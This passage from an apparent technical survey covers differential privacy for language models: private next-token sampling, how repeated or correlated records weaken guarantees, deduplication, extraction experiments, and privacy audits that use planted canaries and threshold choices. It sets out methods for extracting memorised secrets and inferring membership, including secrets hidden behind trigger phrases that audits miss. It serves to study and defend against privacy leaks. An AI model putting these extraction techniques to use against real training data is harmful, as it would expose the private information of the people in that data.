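u_pub + (1/B) · [clip(u₁ − u_pub) + … + clip(u_B − u_pub)]

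On hospital discharge notes, these differences varied about a tenth as much as the logits. Clipping them at C = 1 left more than 95% of them unchanged, while the older method needed a limit of about 8.

*InvisibleInk* defines two sets of documents as neighbours if one document in the first is an empty string in the second. This resembles adding or removing a document, but the number of documents stays the same and does not have to be secret. An empty document gives exactly the public logits, so its difference is zero, and replacing a real document with it moves the average by at most C/B. For n tokens, the total zCDP cost is

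ρ = nC² / (2B²T²)

With C = 1, T = 1 and 50 documents, generating 500 tokens gives a privacy loss of 0.1, the same as in the earlier example with 250 documents at T = 2. At T = 1, clipping the full logits at 10 would require 500 documents for the same privacy loss.

The comparison between the two methods depends on which datasets count as neighbours. In the method of Amin and colleagues, a prompt with an empty document still contributes logits between −c and c, so replacing a real document with an empty one can move the average by 2c/s. This doubles ε to 0.08 per token and raises the total for 500 tokens from about 2.5 to 5.1. Exchanging one real document for another would double the per-token ε of *InvisibleInk* in the same way.

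The second improvement is in how the candidate tokens are chosen. Ordinary language models often sample only from the k most probable tokens, because the many improbable ones would otherwise spoil the text. Here the developer has to choose the candidates without looking at the private data, so the choice cannot depend on the private logits. Using the public model's top k tokens is safe, but it excludes words that are common in the private documents and rare elsewhere, such as the name of a drug.

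Vinod and colleagues enlarge the public set slightly to include every token whose public logit is within 2C/B of the k-th highest. One document can raise a token's logit by C/B and lower the cut-off by C/B, so the enlarged set contains every token that any single document could bring into the top k. When k is 100, this typically adds about ten tokens. Selecting them adds no privacy loss because it uses only public logits. However, if all the documents favour the same rare word, they can together raise its logit by up to C, and the enlarged set may still exclude it.

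In tests on medical, legal and commercial texts, the method needed at most an eighth of the computation used by Amin and colleagues' method to reach similar quality. Quality was measured with MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles real text. On the discharge notes at ε = 10, the method scored about 71–74% with 8 to 16 model runs per token, while the older method scored about 70–72% with 64 to 128.

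The baseline for these scores is 68.6%, the public model's score with no private documents. *InvisibleInk* scored 66.9% with seven documents at ε = 1, so by this measure the documents added nothing. It scored 75.0% with 31 documents at ε = 10.

The guarantee covers documents supplied while the model is running. Vinod and colleagues state that it does not cover leaks from training or fine-tuning. *Private PoEtry* (2026) has a similar scope. It applies the exponential mechanism to clipped log-probabilities to protect the examples in a prompt.

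### When the same reasoning covers fine-tuning records

The argument extends to fine-tuning if each set of logits comes from a separately trained model. Suppose a hospital divides its patient notes into 250 non-overlapping groups and fine-tunes one copy of a public model on each. Changing a note changes only one model, perhaps drastically, but clipping limits that model's effect on the average. Vinod and colleagues consider this case conceptually identical to the one with private prompts.

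The privacy accounting differs in two ways. First, when a note is removed, its model remains and can still produce any logits between −c and c, so Δ is 2c/250. With c = 10 and T = 2, each token has ε = 0.08. Second, every answer uses all 250 models, so each token adds to the privacy loss for every one of the hospital's notes. The hospital cannot spread this loss over separate groups, as an organisation generating synthetic texts can.

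The table shows the total ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ if each answer has 500 tokens. The last column assumes that clipping differences from the public model at 1 would work for fine-tuned models too, which is untested.

| Answers | Full logits clipped at 10, T = 2 | Differences clipped at 1, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 87 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 549 | 46 |

*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* presents PMixED, a related system for fine-tuned models. It also trains models on separate groups of records, but it limits their influence without clipping. For each token, it selects some of the models at random and mixes each one's probabilities with a public model's until the mixture is close enough to the public model's probabilities. It then averages the mixtures and samples the token from that average. The guarantee covers all the records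 used to train one model, which is stronger than protecting a single record. On two large datasets, PMixED at ε = 8 predicted text better than a model trained with DP-SGD.

That comparison depends on how many tokens the system must produce. PMixED divides a fixed budget equally among a number of tokens chosen in advance, so a longer run forces each model closer to the public one. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) measured this effect with GPT-2 and Wikipedia articles. PMixED kept at most 56% of its non-private version's improvement over the public model, and only 1–3% by a million tokens.

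*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later version that screens out queries that would use too much of the privacy budget and calculates the privacy loss from the models' actual outputs. This saves budget when the private and public models make similar predictions. But the calculated loss depends on the private data, so the developer cannot safely publish it without modification. When Vinod and colleagues adapted the system to write long texts from small groups of documents, it sometimes used up its budget after ten tokens.

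### A slower budget with a different guarantee

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani avoid most of this decline by replacing differential privacy with PAC privacy, which limits how well an attacker can guess a secret drawn from a known distribution. They create 128 overlapping training sets, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tune a model on each set. The secret is which of the 128 sets the system picked as the real one.

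All 128 models vote on each token. If they agree, the token reveals nothing about the secret and needs no noise. If they disagree, the system adds noise to the real model's vote in proportion to the disagreement. An attacker who guesses whether a record is in the real set starts with a 50% chance of being right. After n tokens the chance is at most

50% + √(bn/2)

where b limits the information that each token reveals. With b = 2⁻³², this is 51.08% after a million tokens. The system kept 98% of the improvement available to its non-private version, whatever the length of the output.

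A protected record can still appear in the output word for word. In one test, the researchers made some of the models memorize planted strings. The attacker could not tell whether the real model had memorized them, but the system output the strings at almost the same rate whether or not the real model had. Each record is in half the training sets, whichever set is the real one, so the guarantee does not limit how much the output can differ from that of a system in which no model was trained on the record. Differential privacy limits this difference, so a small ε also limits extraction.

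### Hosted models and published parameters

A company that hosts a model under one of these schemes has to count every token it serves. Users can pool their answers, so they all draw on the same privacy budget. When the budget runs out, the company has to stop answering or switch to the public model. It can return a stored answer to a repeated question without using more of the budget, because that does not use the private data again. A model trained with DP-SGD has no such limit, since all its answers are post-processing of weights that are already differentially private.

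The guarantee also requires that users see only sampled tokens. If the service shows the logits or the exact token probabilities, it releases information that the proof does not cover. The guarantee also fails if users can set the temperature to zero, because the formula ε = 2Δ/T then gives no finite limit.

Publishing the parameters removes the protection completely, because the sampler is separate software that anyone who downloads a model can replace. They can read the exact logits, always take the most probable token, or compute the probability the model assigns to a particular patient's note. If the developer publishes all 250 fine-tuned models, an attacker can bypass the averaging by querying each one separately, including the one trained on that note.

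The sampled text is safe to publish, up to the stated ε. By post-processing, the parameters of a new model trained on that text have the same guarantee, provided that the developer neither uses the private records again nor starts from a model trained on them. Amin and colleagues generated between 2,500 and 200,000 synthetic examples per dataset and used them to train classifiers with 110 million parameters.

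Their stated ε does not include the privacy loss from comparing settings on real validation records, so a developer who released such a classifier would have to add that loss.

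## What happens when training records overlap?

Developers usually state a privacy guarantee for one record, but the same phone number may appear in ten. Records can overlap in four ways, and a guarantee of ε per record covers each of them differently:

| Overlap | Example | What ε per record gives |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | One email saved in k inboxes | kε for the email's text |
| Near-copies | k versions of a letter with different greetings | kε for the text the versions share |
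| Several records about one person | A patient's k visits to a clinic | kε for the patient |
| Correlated records | A mother's and a son's results for a genetic disease | ε for each result, but no general limit on what the son's result reveals about his mother |

For copies and clinic visits, the developer can in principle count the records that contain the information and use group privacy to calculate the limit. The developer can't count correlated records this way, because the son's result reveals something about his mother without containing any of her data.

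### Ten copies of one secret

Suppose a training method has ε = 2 per sequence and δ = 0, and ten sequences contain the same random ten-digit number. Removing the number from the data means changing all ten sequences, so the guarantee for the group is ε = 20. Training on them can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the number by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. A single guess that would otherwise have a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right can then have up to about a 5% chance.

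| Copies | ε for the group | Largest increase | Limit for one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in 10 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 2.2 in a million |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | 4.9% |
| 11 | 22 | 3.6 billion times | 36% |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion times | almost 100% |

The exponential mechanism's bounded range barely helps. At ten copies it lowers the limit from 4.9% to 4.6%.

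A nonzero δ also grows with the size of the group. For k records it becomes

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With *VaultGemma*'s ε and δ, ten copies raise δ from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.8%, which brings the limit for the ten-digit number to about 5.7%. If δ were 10⁻⁵ per sequence, the group's δ would exceed 1 at seven copies, so the guarantee would set no limit.

A developer who expects ten copies can reduce ε to 0.2 per sequence, which gives the group ε = 2. Otherwise the secret has to be harder to guess. By the min-entropy rule of Che and colleagues, a secret that appears in ten sequences at ε = 2 per sequence needs about 38.8 bits of min-entropy to keep the risk from one guess below 1 in 1,000, which is more than ten random digits provide but less than twelve.

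### Why the membership limit needs independent records

The limit on membership advantage in the independent-sample game depends on the records being independent. Humphries and colleagues show how it fails without that assumption. Their *mixture game* works as follows:

1. There are K populations, such as the patients of K hospitals. The owner picks one at random, draws n records from it and trains a model.
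2. A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a record from one of the other populations.
3. The attacker, who knows what each population looks like but not which one the owner picked, has to say whether the record was in the training set.

Without the model, the attacker can only guess, because the owner was equally likely to pick any population. If all the populations are identical, this becomes the independent-sample game.

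The proof for independent records averages over the other n − 1 training records, once with the target z in the training set and once with some other record z′ in its place. The other records must have the same distribution in both cases:

Pr(other records | z) = Pr(other records | z′)

This equation is false in the mixture game, where all the records in a training set come from the same hospital. If z comes from hospital A and z′ from hospital B, the two averages cover training sets from different hospitals, so a limit on the effect of one record no longer limits how far apart the averages can be.

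In the most extreme case, each population consists of one record repeated endlessly. The two training sets the attacker must tell apart then differ in all n records. Applying the definition n times limits the ratio of a model's probabilities under the two sets to e^(nε), which is useless for any normal dataset. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, the limit is e¹⁰⁰.

Much weaker dependence can also break the limit. Suppose 60% of hospital A's patients have high blood pressure and 40% of hospital B's do. The owner picks a hospital, draws 1,000 of its patients, and uses the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1 to announce whether most of them have high blood pressure. The announcement will be correct more than 99.9% of the time, so it reveals which hospital the owner picked. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the target matches the announcement will be right for 60% of members and wrong for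 40% of non-members. The attacker's advantage is 0.2, eight times the exponential mechanism's limit of 0.025 for independent records.

The attacker has learned almost nothing about whether the owner used the target's record. The same rule would label 60% of the hospital's other patients as members, including patients whose records the owner never drew.

### Experiments with dependent records

Humphries and colleagues tested this on small neural networks trained with a differentially private optimizer at δ = 10⁻⁵. They used existing attacks, which had no information about the dependence. The simplest attack labels a record as a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. For comparison, they shuffled the members and non-members together, split them again at random and repeated each attack.

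The largest effect came from an artificial split of US census records. A clustering algorithm divided the people in each income class into two groups with different characteristics. The training set was 10,000 people from one group, and the non-members came from the other. For ε of 1 or more, the attacks came close to a perfect advantage of 1, although the limit for independent records at ε = 1 is 0.46. On a smaller dataset about reoffending, the advantage was almost 1 at ε = 10.

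They also varied the share of men in the training set, kept the non-members evenly split between men and women, and deleted the gender column. Training only on women at ε = 0.01 gave the attacker about the same advantage as training on a balanced set with no privacy protection. When at least three quarters of the training set were men, the advantage could be negative. The models predicted women's incomes more accurately even when trained only on men, so the threshold attack tended to label unseen women as members.

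Natural splits gave smaller but still clear increases:

| Members | Non-members | Effect of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from one of four hospitals | Patients from the other three | Significantly higher advantage than after shuffling |
| Students at one Portuguese school | Students at another | Higher than after shuffling |
| Hospital stays in one Texas health region | Stays in all other regions | A modest increase, but large relative to the shuffled result |
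| One research group's extract of US census data | Another group's extract | Considerably higher, and DP-SGD had little effect |

The heart datasets are small, with 123 to 303 patients in each training set. Even after shuffling, the measured advantage slightly exceeded the theoretical limit. Humphries and colleagues attribute this to drawing members and non-members without replacement, which the theory doesn't allow for.

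The gender experiment suggests that the attacks mostly detected which population a person came from. Humphries and colleagues tested the models on 2,500 unseen people with the same share of men as the training set, and accuracy was very similar to accuracy on the members, especially at small ε. An attack using a loss threshold would probably have labelled many of these people as members too. The same check would falsely reassure a developer, because a model that performs equally well on training records and similar new ones seems to have no privacy problem.

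### A person or a population?

Humphries and colleagues say their results do not mean differential privacy is broken. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about what to expect from it when records are correlated.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) trace the dispute in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that a privacy definition should hide the evidence that a person took part in the process that generated the data. If a person's participation also affects other people's records, hiding one record leaves some of that evidence in place, so they concluded that one record can contain all the evidence only when the records are independent. In 2012 they went further and called privacy definitions without assumptions "a myth". Their 2014 journal version makes the narrower claim that if records are correlated, some differentially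 private algorithms leak more than their own stricter standard allows.

Tschantz and colleagues reply with an example adapted from Kifer and Machanavajjhala. Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. If someone changes only the answer Ada submits, the probability of any result changes by at most a factor of e^ε, however closely her health and Byron's are related. If someone could change Ada's genes, Byron's might change too. Both answers would then differ, and the factor could reach e^(2ε).

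Differential privacy therefore limits the *effect* of a person's record on the result, but not the *association* between that person's health and the result, which also depends on other people's records. Tschantz and colleagues prove that the standard definition is equivalent to a limit on this causal effect, with the same ε and no assumption about how the records are related. Limiting the association requires assuming either that the records are independent or that the attacker already knows all the other records. Both sides accept this mathematics.

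In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal argue that the extra assumption often fails in practice. They used information about who was friends with whom to infer people's locations from differentially private results about Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. They propose *dependent differential privacy*, which adds more noise when records are more strongly related. The developer has to know how strong the relationship is, and underestimating it weakens the protection.

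Frank McSherry, who co-invented the exponential mechanism, objected in the comments below their post that differential privacy is meant to conceal the data that come *from* a person, not everything *about* them. Mittal answered that removing someone's genome from a database may not protect their genetic secrets if a close relative's genome is in it. McSherry agreed, but questioned whether people have the right to suppress a relative's contribution to protect their own secrets.

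A dispute over the US census raised the same issue. Researchers had used census data to predict voters' race from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the older data, so the researchers concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the predictions used a general relationship between names, places and race. The prediction for a voter can change if the voter moves across the country, even though the voter's race stays the same.

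Critics and defenders of differential privacy disagree about how to measure what a release reveals. Critics compare what an attacker knows after the release with what they knew before it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this comparison counts every scientific finding as a privacy violation. Defenders compare what the attacker learns when a person's record is used with what they would have learned without that record. Differential privacy limits this difference even when records are correlated.

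When a membership inference experiment draws its non-members from the same population as the members, a successful attack has detected the use of particular records, and the usual limits apply. If the non-members come from a different population, the attack may only have distinguished the two populations.

Recognising a population can still harm the people in it. If a clinic trains on nearly all its patients, an attacker who identifies the clinic and knows that a neighbour goes there can be almost certain that the neighbour's record was used. Leaving that record out would hardly have changed the model or the attacker's conclusion. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider both views useful. The effect of one record matters to a person deciding whether to take part, and the broader association matters to the participants as a group. Someone worried about what a study might reveal about people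 like them would have to persuade the others to stay out too.

### What counts as a member in web text?

It is usually clear whether a table of patients contains a particular record. Membership is harder to determine for text on the web, because people quote, revise and repeat one another's writing. Researchers often count a passage as a member of a training set if the two share an n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, so whether a passage counts depends on the choice of n.

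Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this definition in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They pretrained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted partial matches, it still completed about 1%. Some of the surviving passages had near-copies or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others were predictable patterns such as counting.

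They also built fine-tuning datasets that shared no n-gram of the chosen length with a target text, yet taught a model to complete it. One method used many overlapping fragments of the target, each shorter than that length. The target was not in the data by the n-gram definition, but making the fragments required the whole text.

Under differential privacy, the developer divides the data into fixed records before training, so there is no need to decide whether a passage is a member. But the guarantee for a passage depends on how many records contain parts of it. If 30 fragments in 30 records together reveal a paragraph, a guarantee of ε = 2 per record gives only ε = 60 for the paragraph. A model trained without one of those records may reproduce the paragraph almost as often as a model trained on all 30, so the attack's baseline is high.

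### Sequence, document or person

A developer can choose to protect sequences, documents or people. Sequences are the easiest, because the training software already works with them, but they may not match anything a person would want to protect.

*VaultGemma*'s guarantee covers each sequence separately. If the training mixture repeats a document seven times, a number that occurs once in the document can appear in seven records, although most sources had fewer than three repeats. Seven copies give ε = 14, and an attacker with one guess at a ten-digit number has at most about a 1.4 in 10,000 chance of being right. If ten websites had published the same document, there could be 70 copies, and the guarantee would give no useful limit on that chance.

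Packing documents into fixed-length sequences can also complicate a guarantee for whole documents. Suppose a developer joins all the documents end to end and cuts the result every 1,024 tokens. Deleting one document shifts all the text after it, which may change thousands of sequences. The group-privacy calculation works if the developer considers replacing the document with blank text of the same length instead of deleting it, because only the sequences that contained the document change.

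Protecting people requires the developer to know who wrote each sequence. By group privacy, guaranteeing ε = 2 for someone who wrote 40 sequences requires ε = 0.05 per sequence. The developer can also treat everything a person wrote as one record and clip its combined gradient, which limits that person's influence however much they wrote.

Neither method covers what other people write. If ten colleagues each include an employee's phone number in an email, the number appears in ten people's records. With ε = 2 per person, the guarantee for the number is again ε = 20. As in McSherry's distinction, the guarantee protects text that came from the employee but is much weaker for information about the employee that came from others.

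### Removing duplicates

Deleting copies before training reduces the group size. In the example at ε = 2, going from ten copies to one lowers the limit for the ten-digit number from about 5% to 7.4 in 10 billion. Even if one extra copy remains, the limit is only about 55 in 10 billion.

Deduplication also reduces memorization in models trained without differential privacy. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier work in which removing exactly repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. It also gives exact duplication rates of 6.7% for C4, 18.6% for RealNews and 21.67% for ROOTS, all large text collections.

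Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies and almost as harmful. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten versions of a sequence in a model's training data and then ran a membership test on the original. The test's AUC was 0.90 when all ten were exact copies and 0.87 when each had four tokens replaced, where 0.5 is chance. Replacing four or eight evenly spaced tokens was enough to evade a deduplication tool that looks for repeated runs of 50 tokens. *Merlin* estimates that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies.

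A looser matching rule for deduplication finds more near-copies but also deletes more text that only looks similar. Matching rules based on wording cannot reliably find a phone number that occurs in ten otherwise unrelated emails. Deduplication does not protect a secret that appears only once.

Deduplication can weaken the guarantee. Suppose 100 records are too different from one another to count as duplicates, but each is close enough to one additional record to count as its duplicate. If the tool merges everything connected through that record and keeps only one item, adding the record removes about 100 items from the training set. Two raw datasets that differ in one record then produce training sets that differ in about 100, and ε = 2 for the training step becomes roughly ε = 200 for the full procedure. The developer can state the guarantee for the deduplicated data instead, but it then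 doesn't cover what the deletions reveal.

### When pretraining already included the text

If a letter is in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, private fine-tuning limits only the effect of its use in fine-tuning.

Suppose a model fine-tuned without the letter would still reproduce a sentence from it 30% of the time, because of pretraining. Adding the letter to the fine-tuning data at ε = 2 and δ = 0 can raise this to at most 90.5%. The guarantee limits this increase but not the original 30%. Removing duplicates within the fine-tuning data would not lower the 30% either, because the other copy is in the pretraining data.

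A guarantee for both stages requires both to be private. If pretraining has ε₁ per record and fine-tuning has ε₂, and the letter appears in k₁ pretraining records and k₂ fine-tuning records, the total is

k₁ε₁ + k₂ε₂

If pretraining has ε = 2 and fine-tuning has ε = 5, the total ε for a letter that appears once in each is 7. If pretraining was not private, the total has no finite limit.

Conversely, someone can fine-tune *VaultGemma* on private records without protection and get a model that leaks them. An experiment from November 2026 included this case.

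### How many repetitions does extraction take?

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a secret must appear in the training data before an attacker can extract it. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data contained 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times.

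The attacker gave the model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the output. Noor and colleagues compared ordinary training, training with clipped gradients but no noise, and DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each result is an average over three training runs. The table shows the share of secrets extracted with greedy decoding:

| Model and training | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
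|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, clipping only | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B, clipping only | 0% | 5.1% | 40.8% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B, clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 83.3% |
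| VaultGemma 1B, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| VaultGemma 1B, clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45.0% |
| All four models, DP-SGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column uses different secrets, so some columns might have contained secrets that were easier to extract. Noor and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets, repeated different numbers of times. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty, so repetition itself caused the increase.

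Clipping alone delayed extraction in some models but didn't prevent it, and with Gemma 3 it made extraction more common at 50 copies. With DP-SGD, the attack recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 tests across all models, frequencies and training runs. Sampling ten answers for each secret also recovered none, as did greedy attacks at ε = 3 and ε = 8 on secrets with 1, 10 and 50 copies.

No number of repetitions is safe under ordinary training. In separate runs, Noor and colleagues chose each model's training settings for its accuracy on ordinary tasks. With these settings, extraction at ten copies rose from 1.1% to 93.6% for Gemma 3 and from 0% to 95.8% for VaultGemma. Gemma 3 even revealed an average of 29.8% of the secrets that appeared only once, although this varied widely between runs. VaultGemma's apparent resistance in the table therefore came largely from the training settings, and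 its private pretraining did not protect the new records.

DP-SGD reduced accuracy, which complicates the comparison because a model that has learned little would be expected to leak little. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 78.8% with ordinary training to 47.4%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. MNLI has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing.

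The Gemma 2 results are better evidence that a model can learn useful tasks while preserving privacy. At ε = 5, with settings chosen for accuracy, the model scored 79.2% on MNLI and 0.962 out of 1 on finding personal information in a text it was given. The attack still recovered none of the planted secrets, even those planted 50 times.

DP-SGD protected the repeated secrets much better than the per-record guarantee can explain, at least against these attacks. With ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the group-privacy formula allows an attacker up to a 22% chance of guessing a ten-digit number that appears in three records, and gives no limit for four or more copies. Noor and colleagues warn that larger models, full fine-tuning, better prompts or more samples could reveal more.

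## Can attacks and audits show whether the guarantee holds?

A proof of differential privacy sets an upper limit on how much a model can leak, and a successful attack sets a lower limit. A failed attack sets neither, because a better one might succeed. Noor and colleagues recovered no planted secrets from models trained with DP-SGD, even those repeated 50 times. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models' true ε is smaller than the stated one.

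*MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why attacks understate leakage. First, the strongest membership test compares the exact probability of the released model with and without the target record. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large neural network, so attackers use substitutes such as the model's loss on the record. Second, an attack tests particular records in a particular dataset, while ε has to hold for the worst record in the worst dataset.

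The choice of attack can greatly change the result. Melis and colleagues tested an image classifier, trained without privacy protection, with two versions of LiRA, a membership attack that uses shadow models. The first version used some shadow models trained with each record and some trained without it, and gave an estimated ε of 2.37. The second, which needs less computation, used only models trained without the record and gave 1.11. Neither estimate is an upper limit on what the classifier reveals.

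### From error rates to a lower bound

An audit runs the limits on membership inference in reverse. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so an attack with known error rates shows that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The limit on the attack's failures gives a second bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), and the auditor uses the larger of the two.

Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 and δ = 0. The auditor invents a test record, called a canary, and trains 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without it. The attack outputs "member" for 300 of the models trained with the canary and 50 of the others. These rates suggest that ε is at least ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8, but some of the difference could be due to chance. The auditor therefore calculates a confidence limit for each rate, which puts the TPR at 27.2% or more and the FPR at 6.5% or less. With 95% confidence, ε is at least 1.4, so the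 developer's claim is false. The audit sets no upper limit on ε, so the true value could be 2 or 20.

The number of training runs limits what an audit can prove. With 1,000 models on each side, this formula would give a lower bound on ε of only 5.6, even for an attack that never made a mistake, so the audit could not refute a claim of ε = 8 even if the software were badly flawed.

An auditor who knows the type of mechanism can apply a stricter test. Because an exact exponential mechanism has bounded range, it can multiply the odds FPR/(1 − FPR) by at most e^ε, so the same error rates would refute any claimed ε below about 1.7. For DP-SGD, auditors often assume that the two error rates follow the curve for Gaussian noise. This assumption gives tighter bounds from the same data, as Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection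 Bias*.

### Auditing with one training run

Training thousands of large models is impractical. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get many guesses from a single model instead:

1. Create a set of canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the ordinary data and the included canaries.
3. Score every canary, for example by the model's loss on it.
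4. Guess "in" for the canaries that look most like training data and "out" for those that look least like it, and skip the rest.

When δ = 0, an attacker who starts out 50% confident that a canary was in the training data can become at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1) confident, which is 73.1% at ε = 1. The chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is therefore no higher than the chance of getting at least that many heads in the same number of flips of a coin that lands heads with that probability. This holds even though all the canaries are tested on the same model and their scores are related.

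Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are right. If ε were 1, the chance of getting at least 90 right would be less than 1 in 10,000. The smallest ε consistent with the result at 95% confidence is about 1.6.

Saving computation makes the bounds looser. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method can't recover the true ε even for simple Gaussian noise. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) identifies the main obstacle as interference, where canaries in the same training run affect one another's scores. Researchers are still improving the method. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) looks for easily detected canaries that interfere little with one another. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proves that a combined canary score approaches a Gaussian distribution, which gives the auditor more information from the same run.

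### A lower bound of zero

Bridges and colleagues did a one-run audit of ExpM+NF, their method for approximately drawing a model's parameters from the exponential mechanism. They treated every record as a canary, trained on a random half, and scored each record by how much training had reduced the model's loss on it. They guessed that the higher-scoring half of the records had been used in training and that the other half had not. After 50 repetitions, they reported the third-highest lower bound.

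The audit's result was zero for ExpM+NF at every setting. It was also zero for DP-SGD and for ordinary training with no privacy protection, on both types of model and both medical tasks. But a separate membership attack by Bridges and colleagues had detected some leakage from the non-private logistic regressions. Because the audit missed that leakage, its zero for ExpM+NF is not evidence of privacy. Bridges and colleagues call the attacks "impotent" and suggest that the models' small size, or changes made to the medical records before publication, may have made membership harder to detect.

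Guessing on every record also weakens an audit. Suppose a model trained on half of 10,000 records reveals the membership of 50 unusual ones with certainty and nothing about the others. An auditor who guesses on all 10,000 can expect 5,025 correct answers, but needs at least 5,083 to show that ε is above zero. If the auditor guesses only on those 50, all 50 guesses will be correct, which is enough to show that ε is at least 2.8.

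### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Auditors rarely know in advance how many guesses to make, or how high a record's score should be to count it as a member. Many try every option on the same results and report the largest lower bound. Dorseuil and colleagues showed that this invalidates the stated confidence level, because some options give a large bound by chance.

One simulation ran 10,000 audits per setting on a Gaussian mechanism whose true privacy level was known. At 95% confidence, the lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. When the auditor picked the best threshold afterwards, the bound exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, so a correct program could fail almost one audit in five. More data made the problem worse. In one setting, the error rate rose from 1.8% with 100 samples on each side to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

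Dorseuil and colleagues then repeated several published audits of DP-SGD and recalculated the bounds with valid methods:

| Audit | Stated ε | Bound with threshold chosen afterwards | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs, auditor sees the training steps | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Same audit | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |
| One run, auditor sees the training steps | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Same audit | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 |
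| Many runs, auditor sees only the final model | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Same audit | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

In the simplest valid method, the auditor chooses the threshold on one part of the data and calculates the bound on the rest. In another, the auditor fixes a list of thresholds in advance and applies a stricter confidence level to each. These methods are very cautious, and in the simulations their bounds exceeded the true value in at most 0.42% of audits. Part of the drop in the table therefore comes from this caution, and the rest comes from removing the bias. The auditor also has to choose the method in advance, because reporting the best of several valid bounds reintroduces the bias.

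The practice is still common. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) searches all combinations of "in" and "out" guesses and reports the maximum. Melis and colleagues' auditing tool calculates an "empirical epsilon" by taking the highest upper end of a confidence interval across almost 400 thresholds. That value may be a useful warning sign, but it isn't a lower bound on ε.

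### Leaks that an audit can miss

Che and colleagues show that a successful extraction contradicts the stated ε only if the secret was hard enough to guess without the model. In one experiment at ε = 1, an attacker with four guesses extracted a predictable secret 41% of the time. This would contradict the stated ε only if the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the model were below 15% (41% divided by e). That chance was 35.5%, so the result was consistent with the guarantee.

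The same problem arises with language models. Che and colleagues planted canaries in a Pythia-410m model that they fine-tuned privately at ε = 4. For this ε and a 10% risk of extraction, their rule requires a canary to have about 9.1 bits of min-entropy. Guessing without the fine-tuned model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below that threshold and none of the 39 above it. Auditors who rely on extraction therefore need long random canaries.

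Audits that use only the probabilities of a canary's own text can miss secrets hidden behind trigger phrases. Che and colleagues tested five common audits of this kind on their models with planted triggers. The best audit detected between 8% and 23% of one- or two-token secrets at a 5% false-positive rate, while the trigger recovered them all. For 16-token secrets, the best audit detected at least 94%.

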